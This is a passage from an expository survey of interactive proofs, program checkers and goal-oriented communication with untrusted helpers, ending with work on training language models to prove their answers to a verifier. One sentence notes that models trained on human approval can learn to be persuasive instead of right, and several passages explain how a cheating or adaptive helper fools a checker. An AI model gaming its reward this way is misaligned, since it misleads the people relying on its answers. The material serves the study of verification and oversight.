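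The proof first shows that if an observer is universal for a problem, the problem is in PSPACE. With a helpful helper, the observer usually finishes quickly. It therefore also usually finishes quickly with a helper that chooses its replies only to make the observer finish as soon as possible, and because of soundness, the observer's verdict is still right more than half the time. A program with polynomial memory can work out these replies and the observer's most likely verdict, so it can solve the problem without a helper.

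If L is outside PSPACE, an observer that works with every L-helpful helper can't also be sound, so some helper M can mislead it on some question x. M may not be L-helpful, so Juba and Sudan build a hybrid. Let k be the length of the longest message the observer sends while working on x. The hybrid responds to messages of up to k bits exactly as M would. If a message begins with k + 1 zeros, the hybrid drops the zeros and responds as an L-helpful helper would. The hybrid is L-helpful because an observer that adds the zeros to its messages can use it to decide L. But the original observer never sends a message that long while working on x, so it gets only M's responses and reaches the wrong verdict.

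In the usual interactive proof, the checker understands the prover but doesn't trust it, while here the observer may trust the helper completely but not understand it. The limit is PSPACE in both cases, so the observer gains nothing by assuming good faith. Juba and Sudan suggest that virus detection and spam filtering may involve problems beyond this limit. The theorem doesn't apply to an observer who already shares a language with a helper and has good reason to trust it.

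### The cost of not knowing the language

The search through interpreters is extremely slow. If the shortest efficient interpreter for a helper has ℓ bits, then with a good search order the observer's running time includes a factor of at most 2^(4ℓ). For any given helper, ℓ is a constant, so the running time is still polynomial in the length of the question. But 2^(4ℓ) is about a trillion for an interpreter of only 10 bits, and real programs are much longer.

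This exponential slowdown is unavoidable in general. A helper might ignore every message that doesn't begin with a secret k-bit password. It is still L-helpful, because an observer that knows the password can use it. If a universal observer could reach its verdict before it had time to try all the passwords, then for some password it would get no reply and its verdict would still have to be right. It could therefore solve the problem alone by pretending to talk to a silent helper. No such observer exists unless randomised polynomial-time programs can solve every problem in PSPACE, which few theorists believe.

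### Goals, referees and sensing

In the talk *Universal Semantic Communication*, Sudan (2009) listed the main criticisms of this work. One was that trying every interpreter is too slow. Another was that people rarely communicate in order to compute something, and hardly anyone wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2009), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, responded to the second criticism by extending the theory to almost any kind of goal.

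The model includes a third party, the environment, which is everything outside the observer and the helper. A goal consists of a description of how the environment can behave and a function, called the referee, that classifies each possible course of events as a success or a failure. The observer may never learn the referee's result. If the goal is to print documents, the environment supplies the documents, the printer is the helper, and the referee compares the printed pages with the originals.

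Their simplest example has two printers that receive one bit at a time. One prints each bit as it receives it, and the other prints the opposite. Each is helpful, since some observer can get correct output from it. But without feedback, no single observer can get correct output from both. The printers send nothing back, so the observer behaves the same way with either, and every bit that comes out right on one would come out wrong on the other. If the environment reports whether the last bit was right, the observer can start by assuming it has the ordinary printer, then send the opposite of each bit it wants printed after the first report of failure.

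Goldreich and colleagues call the observer's ability to judge whether it is making progress sensing. A sensing function takes what the observer has seen so far and returns a positive or negative signal. It needs two properties:

- **Safety:** if the observer is failing to achieve the goal, the signal turns negative.
- **Viability:** with the helper in question, there is some strategy under which the signal is positive, perhaps after an initial delay.

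As with completeness and soundness, either property is easy to achieve without the other. Sensing doesn't have to detect every success. In *Compatibility among Diversity*, Juba gives the example of a warehouse robot that delivers a package to a spot the observer's sensors can't see. The observer gets no positive signal at first, but sensing is still viable if the observer can have the obstruction moved.

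Sensing is enough to overcome the lack of a common language. Suppose that for every helper in a class there is a strategy whose signal is viable with that helper and safe with all helpers in the class. If a program can list these strategies, one observer can achieve the goal with every helper in the class by trying them in turn and switching to the next whenever the signal turns negative. The universal observer for PSPACE-complete problems is a special case that uses the interactive proof as its signal.

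Whether sensing is also necessary depends on the goal. In a longer version of *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) show that it is necessary for a one-shot goal, which the observer has to achieve before it stops. If an observer reliably stops only after succeeding, its stopping is itself a safe and viable signal.

For goals that go on indefinitely, an observer can sometimes manage without any feedback. Suppose a day's printing succeeds if the right page appears anywhere in the output, even among many useless pages. On day 1 the observer sends the document in the first format on its list, on day 2 in the first two formats, and so on. Once it reaches a format the printer can read, it succeeds every day, though it never finds out which format worked. This is possible only because the goal allows both a few failed days at the start and any number of wasted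 pages.

Goldreich and colleagues also prove that a signal that is safe with every helpful helper is safe with every helper, including malicious ones. (For goals that go on indefinitely, safety here has to include a limit on how late the warning can come.) The proof again uses padding with zeros. If the signal were unsafe with some malicious helper, it would also be unsafe with a helpful hybrid that behaves like the malicious helper towards ordinary messages but helps anyone who adds enough zeros. An observer therefore can't save effort by designing a check for well-meaning helpers only, unless it knows more about them than that they help someone.

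### Swapped "left" and "right"

Juba and Sudan raise an objection to the whole project of talking to a helper without a shared language. Suppose two speakers' dictionaries match, except that one has swapped "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "anticlockwise", and so on. If the swap is consistent, the conversation makes sense to both speakers and never reveals the mistake. They conclude that a theory has to count any conversation indistinguishable from a success as a success. They don't take this to an extreme, because an observer also can't tell one silent helper from another, and talking to a silent helper is not a success. Sudan defends the principle by arguing that two messages the observer can't tell apart are equally useful to it.

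That is true only if the observer's goal depends only on what it can see. The two printers are a counterexample. Without feedback, the observer's experience is the same with both, but one prints a correct page and the other prints its negative, which people who read the page will notice. Likewise, a driver who follows the swapped directions ends up on the wrong street. The later theory handles this better because the referee decides what counts as a success, and the observer only has a signal. If two conversations look the same to the observer and the referee accepts only one, no signal can be both safe and viable.

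The objection is weaker when the observer is the one who states the problem. If a helper's words for "yes" and "no" are swapped, the interactive proof fails, and the observer eventually tries an interpreter that reverses them. But a successful proof doesn't show that the observer has learned the helper's language. Juba cites the philosopher W. V. Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate as a reason to aim only for achieving goals. In that functional sense, an observer understands a helper if it can use the helper to do something it could not do alone.

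### Cheaper ways to find a common language

Files for PostScript printers should begin with "%!PS-Adobe". This string is formally a password, but the designers expected software to know it and didn't mean it to keep anyone out. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2010) models such expectations with two probability distributions. Q gives the designer's probability for each strategy that an observer might use, and P is the observer's guess at Q. The agreement α between P and Q is the sum, over all strategies, of the smaller of the two probabilities.

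Suppose a printer's designer expects 60% of observers to use format A and 40% to use format B. An observer assigns 10% probability to A, 10% to B and 80% to a third format, so α = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the observer draws formats at random from its own distribution, about one attempt in five uses a format the printer was designed for.

In their theorem, the observer's running time is polynomial in 1/α, the length of the question and the time that a typical expected observer would need. (In α alone, the bound grows roughly as 1/α².) The observer can hedge by splitting its probability evenly between two guesses at Q, which gives it at least half the better guess's agreement with Q. A random 40-bit password still keeps the observer out, since α is then typically no more than about one in a trillion. A bad guess at Q slows the observer down but doesn't make it accept false claims, because it still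 checks every answer.

Finding a good guess is hard. Juba concedes that nobody yet knows how to design helpers that work well with a natural family of strategies on nontrivial goals. Juba and Vempala show in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* that some common expectation is essential. In simplified form, suppose that for every distribution the observer might draw its strategies from, there is a helper with which each attempt has at most a 0.1% chance of success. Then even if the observer chooses its strategies by a cleverer method, there is some helper with which it needs at least 333 attempts for an even chance of success.

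Juba and Vempala also study goals in which each round is a separate task and the sensing signal, which indicates whether the observer's response was right, arrives one round later. Finding the right strategy is then the same problem as online learning, in which a learner answers a series of questions, finds out after each whether it was right, and tries to limit its total mistakes. The incoming messages correspond to the questions. A learner that makes at most m mistakes can be turned into an observer that makes at most m + 1 errors, and a universal observer for such goals can also serve as a learner.

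This can be far better than trying every strategy. Suppose the right strategy multiplies ten incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds up the results and sends 1 if the total reaches a threshold. If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers from −15 to 15, there are about 25 quadrillion combinations. A learner for such rules makes on the order of n²(b + log n) mistakes, where n is the number of weights and b is roughly the number of bits in each. Here that is in the hundreds, apart from a constant factor.

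For more complicated strategies, feedback that is only "right" or "wrong" may carry too little information. Suppose the observer receives 20 bits and must return 20 bits, each of which shows whether a certain set of the incoming bits contains an odd number of ones. With only right-or-wrong feedback, any learner makes more than 524,000 mistakes in the worst case. If the feedback also identifies one wrong bit in each wrong response, a learner can master the task with at most 400 mistakes. So a designer who wants a helper to be easy to use should make its feedback as specific as possible.

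These methods are still far from practical use. Goldreich and colleagues regard their solutions as proofs of feasibility and don't recommend implementing them. The survey *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022) concludes that the theory can so far guide the design of only very simple systems, such as a server communicating with a printer, though it has laid the foundation for later work on communication with a goal.

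### Helpfulness as a reduction in error

Learning theory has a less demanding definition. *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017) considers a receiver, which may be a person or a simple statistical model. Let e₀ be the receiver's expected error on some distribution of cases, and e₁ its expected error after using information from a procedure. The procedure is δ-interpretable if e₁ ≤ δe₀. The smaller the δ for which this holds, the more the information helped. If it holds only for δ above 1, the information increased the receiver's error.

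In one of their examples, the receiver is a simple model that predicts people's medical costs, with an average error of 103.64% of mean spending. A procedure based on a more complex model selects 19 groups of diagnoses for the simple model to use, and the error falls to 95.83%, so δ is about 0.925. In another, a short list of rules led an engineer at a semiconductor factory to fix a problem with gas flows. The share of wafers that met the specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the failure rate fell from 20% to 19% and δ is 0.95.

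Both definitions measure help by what a receiver can do with it. Answers masked by a fresh coin toss don't reduce anyone's error, so δ can't fall below 1. But an L-helpful helper only needs to help some observer, while δ measures the effect on one particular receiver. A helper that replies in a code this receiver doesn't know may be L-helpful and still leave the receiver with δ = 1. L-helpfulness also requires success on every question, while δ depends on an average.

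The definition of δ has no equivalent of sensing. To calculate e₀ and e₁, somebody has to know the right answers, or at least measure the results. The factory could do this by counting its good wafers, but an observer that can't recognise a wrong answer can't calculate its own δ.

### A helper that is biased on one topic

Suppose an engineer asks a helper whether programs that run in limited memory will ever crash. This problem is PSPACE-complete. The helper is wrong about every program made by one company and right about all others. The engineer alone is wrong 20% of the time, whoever made the program, but adopts the helper's answers when they are available.

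If 1% of the programs come from that company, the engineer's error falls from 20% to 1%, and δ = 0.05, an excellent result. If half of them do, the error rises to 50%, and δ = 2.5. The helper lowers the engineer's overall error as long as the company's share is below 20%. Dhurandhar and colleagues let the user reweight the distribution towards a region of interest, and on the company's programs alone δ is 5. The definition can therefore expose the bias, but only if somebody thinks to check that company separately.

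They also propose a robustness condition, which compares performance on an ordinary test set with performance on an altered one. Once the receiver has the information, the extra error on the altered set may be at most γ times what it was before. If the altered set consists of the company's programs, the engineer's extra error rises from zero to 99 percentage points, so no value of γ satisfies the condition. But this test also requires somebody to suspect the topic in advance.

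Under Juba and Sudan's definition, the same helper is L-helpful if an observer can recognise the company's programs, because the observer can then reverse the answers about them and be right every time. If the helper instead says that none of the company's programs will ever crash, those replies contain no information, so the helper is L-helpful only if some observer can get the answers another way. The observer might rewrite a program so that the helper no longer recognises where it came from, or translate the question into a different PSPACE problem. If no such method works, the helper isn't L-helpful, however rare the company's programs are.

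A universal observer doesn't need information about the bias in either case. It tries interpreters until one successfully reverses or disguises the questions, and if none does, it uses its own slow search. The bias can slow the observer greatly, but the chance of a wrong verdict stays below the same limit for every program, including the company's. This protection applies only to questions with a formal standard of correctness, and many questions depend on human judgement instead.

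Many real helpers can't answer every question of a given kind, even when they try to. Juba and Sudan give a weaker definition of helpfulness for these helpers. It applies to problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that an observer can check. The helper only has to supply valid certificates, after suitable translation, for a noticeable fraction of the questions drawn from a given distribution. They prove that a universal observer exists under this definition too, and that after enough questions it obtains certificates for a noticeable fraction of them.

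In the engineer's case, a certificate could be an input that makes a program crash within a reasonable time. The biased helper meets this definition if it supplies such inputs for everyone's programs except the company's. The engineer can run the program on each input, so the helper can't invent a crash. But when the helper supplies no input for one of the company's programs, the engineer can't tell whether the program has no fault or the helper is hiding one.

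## Checking one answer by asking related questions

An engineer can confirm a helper's report that a program crashes by running the program, but cannot confirm in this way a report that it never crashes. For some problems with this asymmetry, an observer can check both kinds of answer by asking the helper further questions and seeing whether its answers are consistent. How well this works depends on whether the helper is fixed or adaptive. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) studies the fixed case, which is simpler, for computer programs.

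Let f be the function that a program P should compute. A checker for f is a randomised polynomial-time program that receives an input x and can query P. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, give the two conditions it has to meet:

1. If P is right on every input, the checker returns "correct" with probability at least 2/3, whatever x is.
2. If P(x) differs from f(x), the checker returns "incorrect" with probability at least 2/3.

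The conditions allow the checker to return either verdict when P is right about x but wrong about some other input. So "correct" is evidence only about P(x), while "incorrect" means that P has a fault somewhere, though perhaps not at x. An observer therefore has to run the checker separately for each question.

Because P is fixed, repeated runs on the same x are independent, and a majority vote can raise the 2/3 probability as close to 1 as the observer likes. Blum and Kannan also require a checker to be simpler than any known program for f. Otherwise the checker could compute the answer itself without using P.

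### Are these two graphs the same?

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the vertices of one turns it into the other. The renumbering is a certificate for "isomorphic", but "not isomorphic" has no obvious certificate. Given a program P that should decide whether G₁ and G₂ are isomorphic, the checker works as follows:

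1. It asks P about G₁ and G₂.
2. If P answers "isomorphic", the checker uses P to find a renumbering. It marks vertex 1 of G₁ by attaching a large cluster of new vertices, attaches an identical cluster to some vertex of G₂, and asks P whether the marked graphs are isomorphic. If P says no, the checker moves the cluster in G₂ to another vertex. If P says yes, it keeps both marks and goes on to vertex 2 of G₁ with a cluster of a different size. Once every vertex has a partner, the checker tries out the renumbering and returns "correct" if it works. If it doesn't work, or if P rejects every possible partner for some vertex, the verdict is "incorrect".
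3. If P answers "not isomorphic", the checker runs k rounds. In each round it tosses a coin to choose G₁ or G₂, renumbers the chosen graph at random to get a graph H, and asks P whether G₁ and H are isomorphic. P should say yes if H came from G₁ and no if it came from G₂. The checker returns "incorrect" at the first unexpected answer, and "correct" if there is none.

For graphs with ten vertices, step 2 takes at most 55 questions, although there are 3,628,800 possible renumberings. It always catches a false answer of "isomorphic", because no renumbering makes the two graphs match.

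Suppose instead that P wrongly outputs "not isomorphic". Random renumberings of G₁ and G₂ then have the same distribution, so H gives no information about the coin. Whatever P answers, it matches the expected answer with probability 1/2. P therefore passes all k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds and about one in a million for twenty. A program that is right about all graphs always passes.

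### Correcting a helper that is usually right

Bob can learn from a checker that 42 is wrong without learning the right answer. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) shows how an observer can sometimes get the right answer out of a faulty program.

Suppose P should take a whole number x from 0 to 100 and return the remainder when 7x is divided by 101. It is right for every input except x = 20, where it returns 42 instead of 39. P gives the same wrong answer if asked about 20 again.

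The function is linear, so f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), with all sums taken modulo 101. The observer can therefore pick a random number r, ask for P(x + r) and P(r), and subtract the second answer from the first. With x = 20 and r = 33, it asks about 53 and 33, gets 68 and 29, and finds 68 − 29 = 39.

For any particular x, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input. If P is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two answers is wrong with probability 1%. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%, so a single trial gives f(x) with probability at least 98%. In the example, only r = 0 and r = 20 fail, so the probability is 99/101. The majority of five trials is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. Course notes from MIT, which use the equivalent formula P(x − r) + P(r), point out that this takes far fewer questions than learning the function would.

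The observer still has to know that P is wrong on only a few inputs, and it can use a self-tester to estimate whether this is true. In Mori and Itoh's definition, a self-tester must pass programs whose error rate is at most ε₁ and fail those whose error rate is at least ε₂, and it may pass or fail those in between. For a linear function, the observer can run the test without knowing any correct answers, by picking x and y at random and checking whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). In the example, this check fails for 298 of the 10,201 possible pairs, or 2.9%, so about a hundred repetitions have a 95% chance of exposing the single fault.

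If P rarely fails the test, it is mostly linear. Let δ be the probability that the test fails, and let g(x) be the most common value of P(x + y) − P(y) over all y. If P(x) differs from g(x), then P(x + y) − P(y) differs from P(x) for at least half of all y, and the test fails for each of those y. P and g therefore differ on at most a 2δ fraction of inputs. If δ is below 2/9, g is linear, though the proof is longer. P then agrees with a linear function on at least a 1 − 2δ fraction of inputs, and the correction procedure recovers that function everywhere.

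Moshkovitz (2016) notes in *Linearity Testing* that a test needs at least three questions. When the inputs are strings of bits and the outputs are single bits, any answers to two different nonzero questions fit some linear function, so two such answers can't contradict each other.

Passing the test doesn't show which linear function P computes. If f multiplies by 7, a program that multiplies by 8 still passes every time. To tell them apart, the observer needs one outside fact, such as f(1) = 7, to compare with the corrected value at 1. One fact is enough because g(1) determines the rest of g. A linear function of n-bit strings is determined by n values, so in that case the observer needs n facts. The test also doesn't show whether P is right about a particular x. To check that, the observer has to run the correction.

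A self-tester and a self-corrector together make a checker, which tests the program P, computes the corrected answer at the input x and compares it with P(x). Conversely, running a checker on random inputs gives a self-tester, but only a perfect program is certain to pass, so a program with a few harmless faults may fail.

### Which problems allow correction

The correction works because linear functions are random self-reducible. This means that an observer can compute f(x) from the values of f at other inputs, each of which is random on its own. Multiplication of matrices modulo a prime has the same property. To multiply A by B, the observer picks random matrices R and S and uses

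AB = (A + R)(B + S) − (A + R)S − R(B + S) + RS.

Each of the four products on the right involves a random pair of matrices, so a program that is wrong on 1% of pairs gives the right result with probability at least 96%. The observer only has to add and subtract matrices.

Polynomials modulo a large enough prime are random self-reducible too. If f has degree d, the observer draws a random line through x, asks for f at d + 1 other points on the line, and reconstructs f(x) from the answers. The permanent of a 10 × 10 matrix (the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus) is a polynomial of degree 10 in the entries, so this takes 11 questions. If a program is wrong on 1% of matrices, this method gives the right permanent at least 89% of the time, and a majority vote over repeated runs improves on that.

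For these problems, a rare trigger input in a fixed helper is much less of a threat than the earlier sampling bounds suggest. The observer can ask random questions instead of the trigger question, and the helper answers nearly all of those correctly.

Many problems lack this property, and some of them still have checkers. Mori and Itoh construct such a problem, assuming that one-way permutations exist. These are scramblings of n-bit strings that are easy to compute but infeasible to undo. A question in their problem consists of three n-bit strings. The answer is always "no" unless the third string is all zeros, in which case finding the answer amounts to undoing a scrambling. A trivial program can say "yes" whenever the third string is all zeros and "no" otherwise. With n = 20, it is wrong on fewer than one question in a million. If a self-corrector could correct this program on every question,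 an observer could undo the scrambling without any help. That is infeasible by assumption, so the problem has no self-corrector, and a program can be right on nearly every question without being able to answer the hard ones.

### When the helper plans ahead

An adaptive helper easily defeats the correction procedure. Suppose it has said that the answer for 20 is 42, and the observer asks about 53 and 33. The helper notices that 53 − 33 = 20. It gives the correct answer for 53, which is 68, but says 26 instead of 29 for 33, so the difference is again 42. Repeating the procedure with new values of r only adds votes for the wrong answer.

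The graph isomorphism checker still works, because the helper can't tell which answer would pass the check. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined interactive proofs for helpers of this kind. In *Computational Complexity*, Arora and Barak (2007) define completeness and soundness for yes-or-no problems with a randomised polynomial-time observer. Completeness means that some helper can make the observer accept a true "yes" with probability at least 2/3. Soundness means that no helper can make it accept a false "yes" with probability above 1/3.

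The second limit applies even to helpers that remember the whole conversation, have unlimited computing power and know the observer's program. But they don't see the observer's coin tosses and can learn about them only from the observer's messages.

Arora and Barak's first example is a taste test. Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur tosses a coin to decide which drink goes on the left and pours one of each. She then has to say which is which. If she can't taste the difference, her chance of getting 50 rounds right is less than one in a quadrillion, even if she studies the earlier rounds carefully.

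An observer that flips no random coins gains nothing from conversation, because the helper could predict every question and write down the whole exchange in advance. This transcript would be an ordinary certificate, so the problems that such an observer can check are exactly those in NP.

For graphs, the interactive proof of "not isomorphic" is essentially step 3 of the checker. The observer secretly flips a coin to choose G₁ or G₂ and sends H, a randomly relabeled copy of the chosen graph. The helper must say which graph H came from. If the two graphs are isomorphic, H is equally likely to have come from either. Each coin flip is independent of the earlier rounds, so even a helper that remembers them perfectly has to guess. If the helper could see the coin, it could give the expected answer every time.

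The observer's coin tosses do not have to be secret. Every interactive proof with hidden coins has a counterpart in which the observer reveals each toss immediately, with at most two extra messages. To check that two graphs G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic, the counterpart uses the set of all graphs isomorphic to either one. If both graphs have ten vertices and no symmetries, this set has 7,257,600 members if they are not isomorphic and 3,628,800 if they are. The observer announces a random rule that assigns a short string to every graph, along with a random target string, and the helper must produce a member of the set that is assigned the target string. The helper can succeed noticeably more often with the larger set, so enough repetitions distinguish the two cases. The helper sees the observer's random choices, but only after the two graphs, and therefore the set, have been fixed.

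### Checking a sum that is too long to add up

The sum-check protocol makes the helper commit itself step by step. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund describe a version that lets an observer check the sum of a polynomial h over all ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1.

Take h(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂ + 3x₁ + 2x₂, and do all arithmetic modulo 101. The four values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the sum is 11. An honest helper proves this as follows:

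1. It sends the polynomial g₁(x) = x² + 6x + 2, which is h(x, 0) + h(x, 1). The observer confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 2 + 9 = 11. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and computes g₁(5) = 57.
2. The helper now has to show that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = 57. It sends g₂(x) = 27x + 15, which is h(5, x). The observer confirms that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 15 + 42 = 57, picks another random number, say 10, and computes g₂(10) = 285, which is 83 modulo 101.
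3. The observer works out h(5, 10) for itself. It is also 83, so the observer accepts.

Now suppose the helper claims that the sum is 12. The true g₁ would fail the first test, so the helper must send a different polynomial, such as x² + 7x + 2. This passes, since 2 + 10 = 12, but it agrees with the true g₁ only at x = 0. When the observer picks 5, the false polynomial gives 62 instead of 57, and the helper has to defend a new false claim about a shorter sum. It might send 32x + 15, which passes because 15 + 47 = 62. The observer then picks 10, where this polynomial gives 335, or 32 modulo 101. The observer computes h(5, 10) = 83 and rejects the claim because the two values differ.

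Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. In each round, the observer's random number therefore makes a false claim true with probability at most 2/101. Over both rounds, the helper avoids detection with probability at most 4/101, or about 4%. With a prime near a billion in place of 101, the limit is about four in a billion. Planning ahead doesn't help, because the helper has to send each polynomial before it learns where the observer will evaluate it.

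The observer could add four numbers without a protocol, but with 50 variables the sum has more than a quadrillion terms. Checking it takes only 50 rounds and one evaluation of h. In general, the chance that a false answer goes undetected is at most d times the number of variables, divided by the number of values the observer picks from.

### How far interactive proofs reach

Statements in logic can be turned into sums like these by replacing "u and v" with the product uv and "not u" with 1 − u. The resulting polynomial is 1 when an assignment of true and false satisfies the statement and 0 when it doesn't, so its sum over all assignments is the number of solutions. The prime has to be larger than the number of assignments, or a nonzero count could be a multiple of the prime and be treated as zero. A helper can then prove that no timetable meets a given list of requirements by proving that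 the number of solutions is zero.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced this method, and Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE. Many of these problems alternate between "there is" and "for every", as in the claim that a Hex player has a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the player wins. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) summarises the protocol's error. In each of r rounds, the observer picks one of q possible choices at random, and at most m of them are bad. It can accept a false claim only if it makes a bad choice, so the chance of an error is at most mr/q. With 1,000 rounds, 1,000 bad choices in each and q around 2¹⁰⁰, that is less than 10⁻²⁴.

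No interactive proof can go beyond PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can work out the helper's best replies by itself. Juba and Sudan's universal observer has the same limit for much the same reason. Theorists write the result for interactive proofs as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have such proofs.

A bounded observer can thus check any answer that a helper could find with polynomial memory, without trusting the helper. But the honest helper may need exponential time, although Amit and colleagues point to proofs for large classes of easier computations in which it needs only polynomial time. The observer also needs an exact mathematical description of the problem. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that the theorem doesn't carry over to computations that consult a human judge.

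Interactive proofs have begun to appear in working software. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker that supports its answers with interactive proofs. A model checker is a tool that decides whether a hardware or software design can ever violate its specification. *Sable* (2026) applies the sum-check protocol to large language models to prove that a model with particular weights produced a particular output, with every bit computed as specified.

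A company could use such a proof to show that it hadn't swapped in a cheaper model. But the proof doesn't show that the output is true, because it checks only that the model computed it. The system is also only for models with public weights so far. About 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights. The proof also assumes that the weights lie within certain ranges, which an observer can't confirm if the weights are secret.

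### What an observer gains from a fixed helper

IP = PSPACE holds for adaptive helpers. Babai and colleagues prove that an observer that knows its helper is fixed can check exactly the problems in NEXP. These are the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE and is almost certainly larger, so an observer can almost certainly check more with a fixed helper than with an adaptive one. NEXP also contains problems that provably have no polynomial-time solution.

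They compare a fixed helper to a very long written proof. The observer can't read the whole proof but can look up any line, and the lines don't change based on what the observer has already read. In their protocol, the fixed helper stores a huge table of values of a polynomial. The observer first runs a more elaborate test, related to the linearity test, to check that the table is close to some polynomial of low degree. It then runs the sum-check protocol, but uses the table to look up the last value it needs instead of computing it. An adaptive helper would defeat this check. In the example with the false sum of 12, it would report that h(5, 10) is 32, and the observer would accept.

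Two adaptive helpers can replace a fixed one if they can't communicate. The observer asks the first helper all its questions, then asks the second helper one of those questions, chosen at random. If the first helper tailored its answers to the conversation, the second doesn't know which conversation its answer has to match. With 100 questions, each run has at least a 1% chance of catching a cheating pair, so the pair has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 runs undetected. This works even if the helpers agree on a strategy beforehand, so two sessions with the same language model could serve as the two helpers, as long as nothing passes between them during a run.

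Blum and Kannan's checkers are interactive proofs with two restrictions. The honest helper may only answer instances of the problem it was built to solve, and the dishonest helper must be a fixed program. The lecture slides *Interactive Proofs* explain the first restriction with a vendor who sells an exotic computer for deciding whether graphs are isomorphic. A customer suggests that the machine could prove each answer with an interactive proof, but the vendor replies that it can't run the prover's program.

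For graph isomorphism, the prover only needs to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic, because "did H come from G₁ or G₂?" is itself a question of that kind. If an observer can get all of the prover's replies by asking about instances of the original problem, the proof becomes a checker, with the program in the role of the prover. This is possible for every PSPACE-complete problem, and Juba and Sudan's universal observer relies on it. It's less clear whether it's possible for a problem like Sudoku (on grids of any size), because the sum-check proof that a puzzle has no solution requires the prover to count solutions, which seems harder than deciding whether there is one.

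### Models that learn to prove their answers

A language model doesn't come with a prover's program either, but developers can train one to behave like a prover. Amit and colleagues call a model β-Self-Proving if, for a question drawn from the distribution μ, it gives an answer and convinces the observer of it with probability at least β. The observer is a program that somebody has written by hand for one kind of question and proved to be sound. Unlike soundness, the model's success at proving is only an average, since no training method can guarantee that a model will behave perfectly on all inputs. (PAC verification, by contrast, concerns a learned hypothesis as a whole and not its answer to each question.)

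Transcript Learning, one of two proposed training methods, starts with a collection of conversations in which an honest prover convinced the observer, and trains the model to reproduce the prover's side. Under simplifying assumptions, the number of conversations required grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages, so halving their length cuts the number to a quarter. One assumption is that a certain measure of success is a concave function of the model's parameters, which isn't true of neural networks in general.

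If running an honest prover takes too much computation, a developer may be able to produce the conversations by working backwards. Suppose a model should output a prime p together with the factors of p − 1. Factoring a large p − 1 is hard, but the developer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. However, the model may learn the quirks of this construction rather than a skill that works on other inputs.

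The other method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no recorded conversations. The model talks to a simulated observer, and the training algorithm reinforces the model's responses whenever the observer accepts. The model has to succeed occasionally from the start, or there is nothing to reinforce. Models trained on human approval can learn to be persuasive instead of right, but a sound observer prevents this because it almost never accepts a wrong answer.

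Amit and colleagues tested both methods on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, the model supplies the coefficients 1 and −1. The observer confirms that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so none can be larger than 53. No coefficients can make a wrong answer pass this check, so the soundness error is zero.

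They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

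The text of the paper gives 79.3% for the model with reinforcement learning. After plain Transcript Learning, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof for 38.5% of the pairs. An observer would have to reject these along with the wrong answers. Reinforcement learning reduced this share but took more than a month on one graphics processor. Adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the coefficients, worked much better, and each run took about 75 minutes. The models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed, so they hadn't just learned to copy out the steps.

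The experiment shows that a model can learn to produce proofs, but it's a modest test of the theory. Each proof is an ordinary certificate, sent in a single message, so the experiment doesn't test random questions or conversation. Computing a greatest common divisor is also easy enough that the observer hardly needs a helper. Each new kind of question requires a new observer and, with present methods, a new model.

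*A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) is the same work under a new title. The paper treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now widely used to train large language models, as an implementation of its second method. In practice, though, those rewards often come from comparing a model's answer with a known correct one. This can make the model more accurate, but a user who doesn't have the correct answer can't repeat the comparison, and so gets no guarantee about any single answer.

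Other researchers have replaced the handwritten observer to cover more kinds of question. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), the observer is a trained network. In Zhang and colleagues' work it is a person, so they need a bound on how often that person makes mistakes. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses one language model to question another, with no special training for either and no claim of formal soundness. It tests only whether the answers that the questioning model accepts are more accurate than those it rejects. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, that difference disappeared. The paper attributes this to the questioning model lacking the subject knowledge to check the individual steps of an argument.

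## Answers whose correctness depends on human judgement

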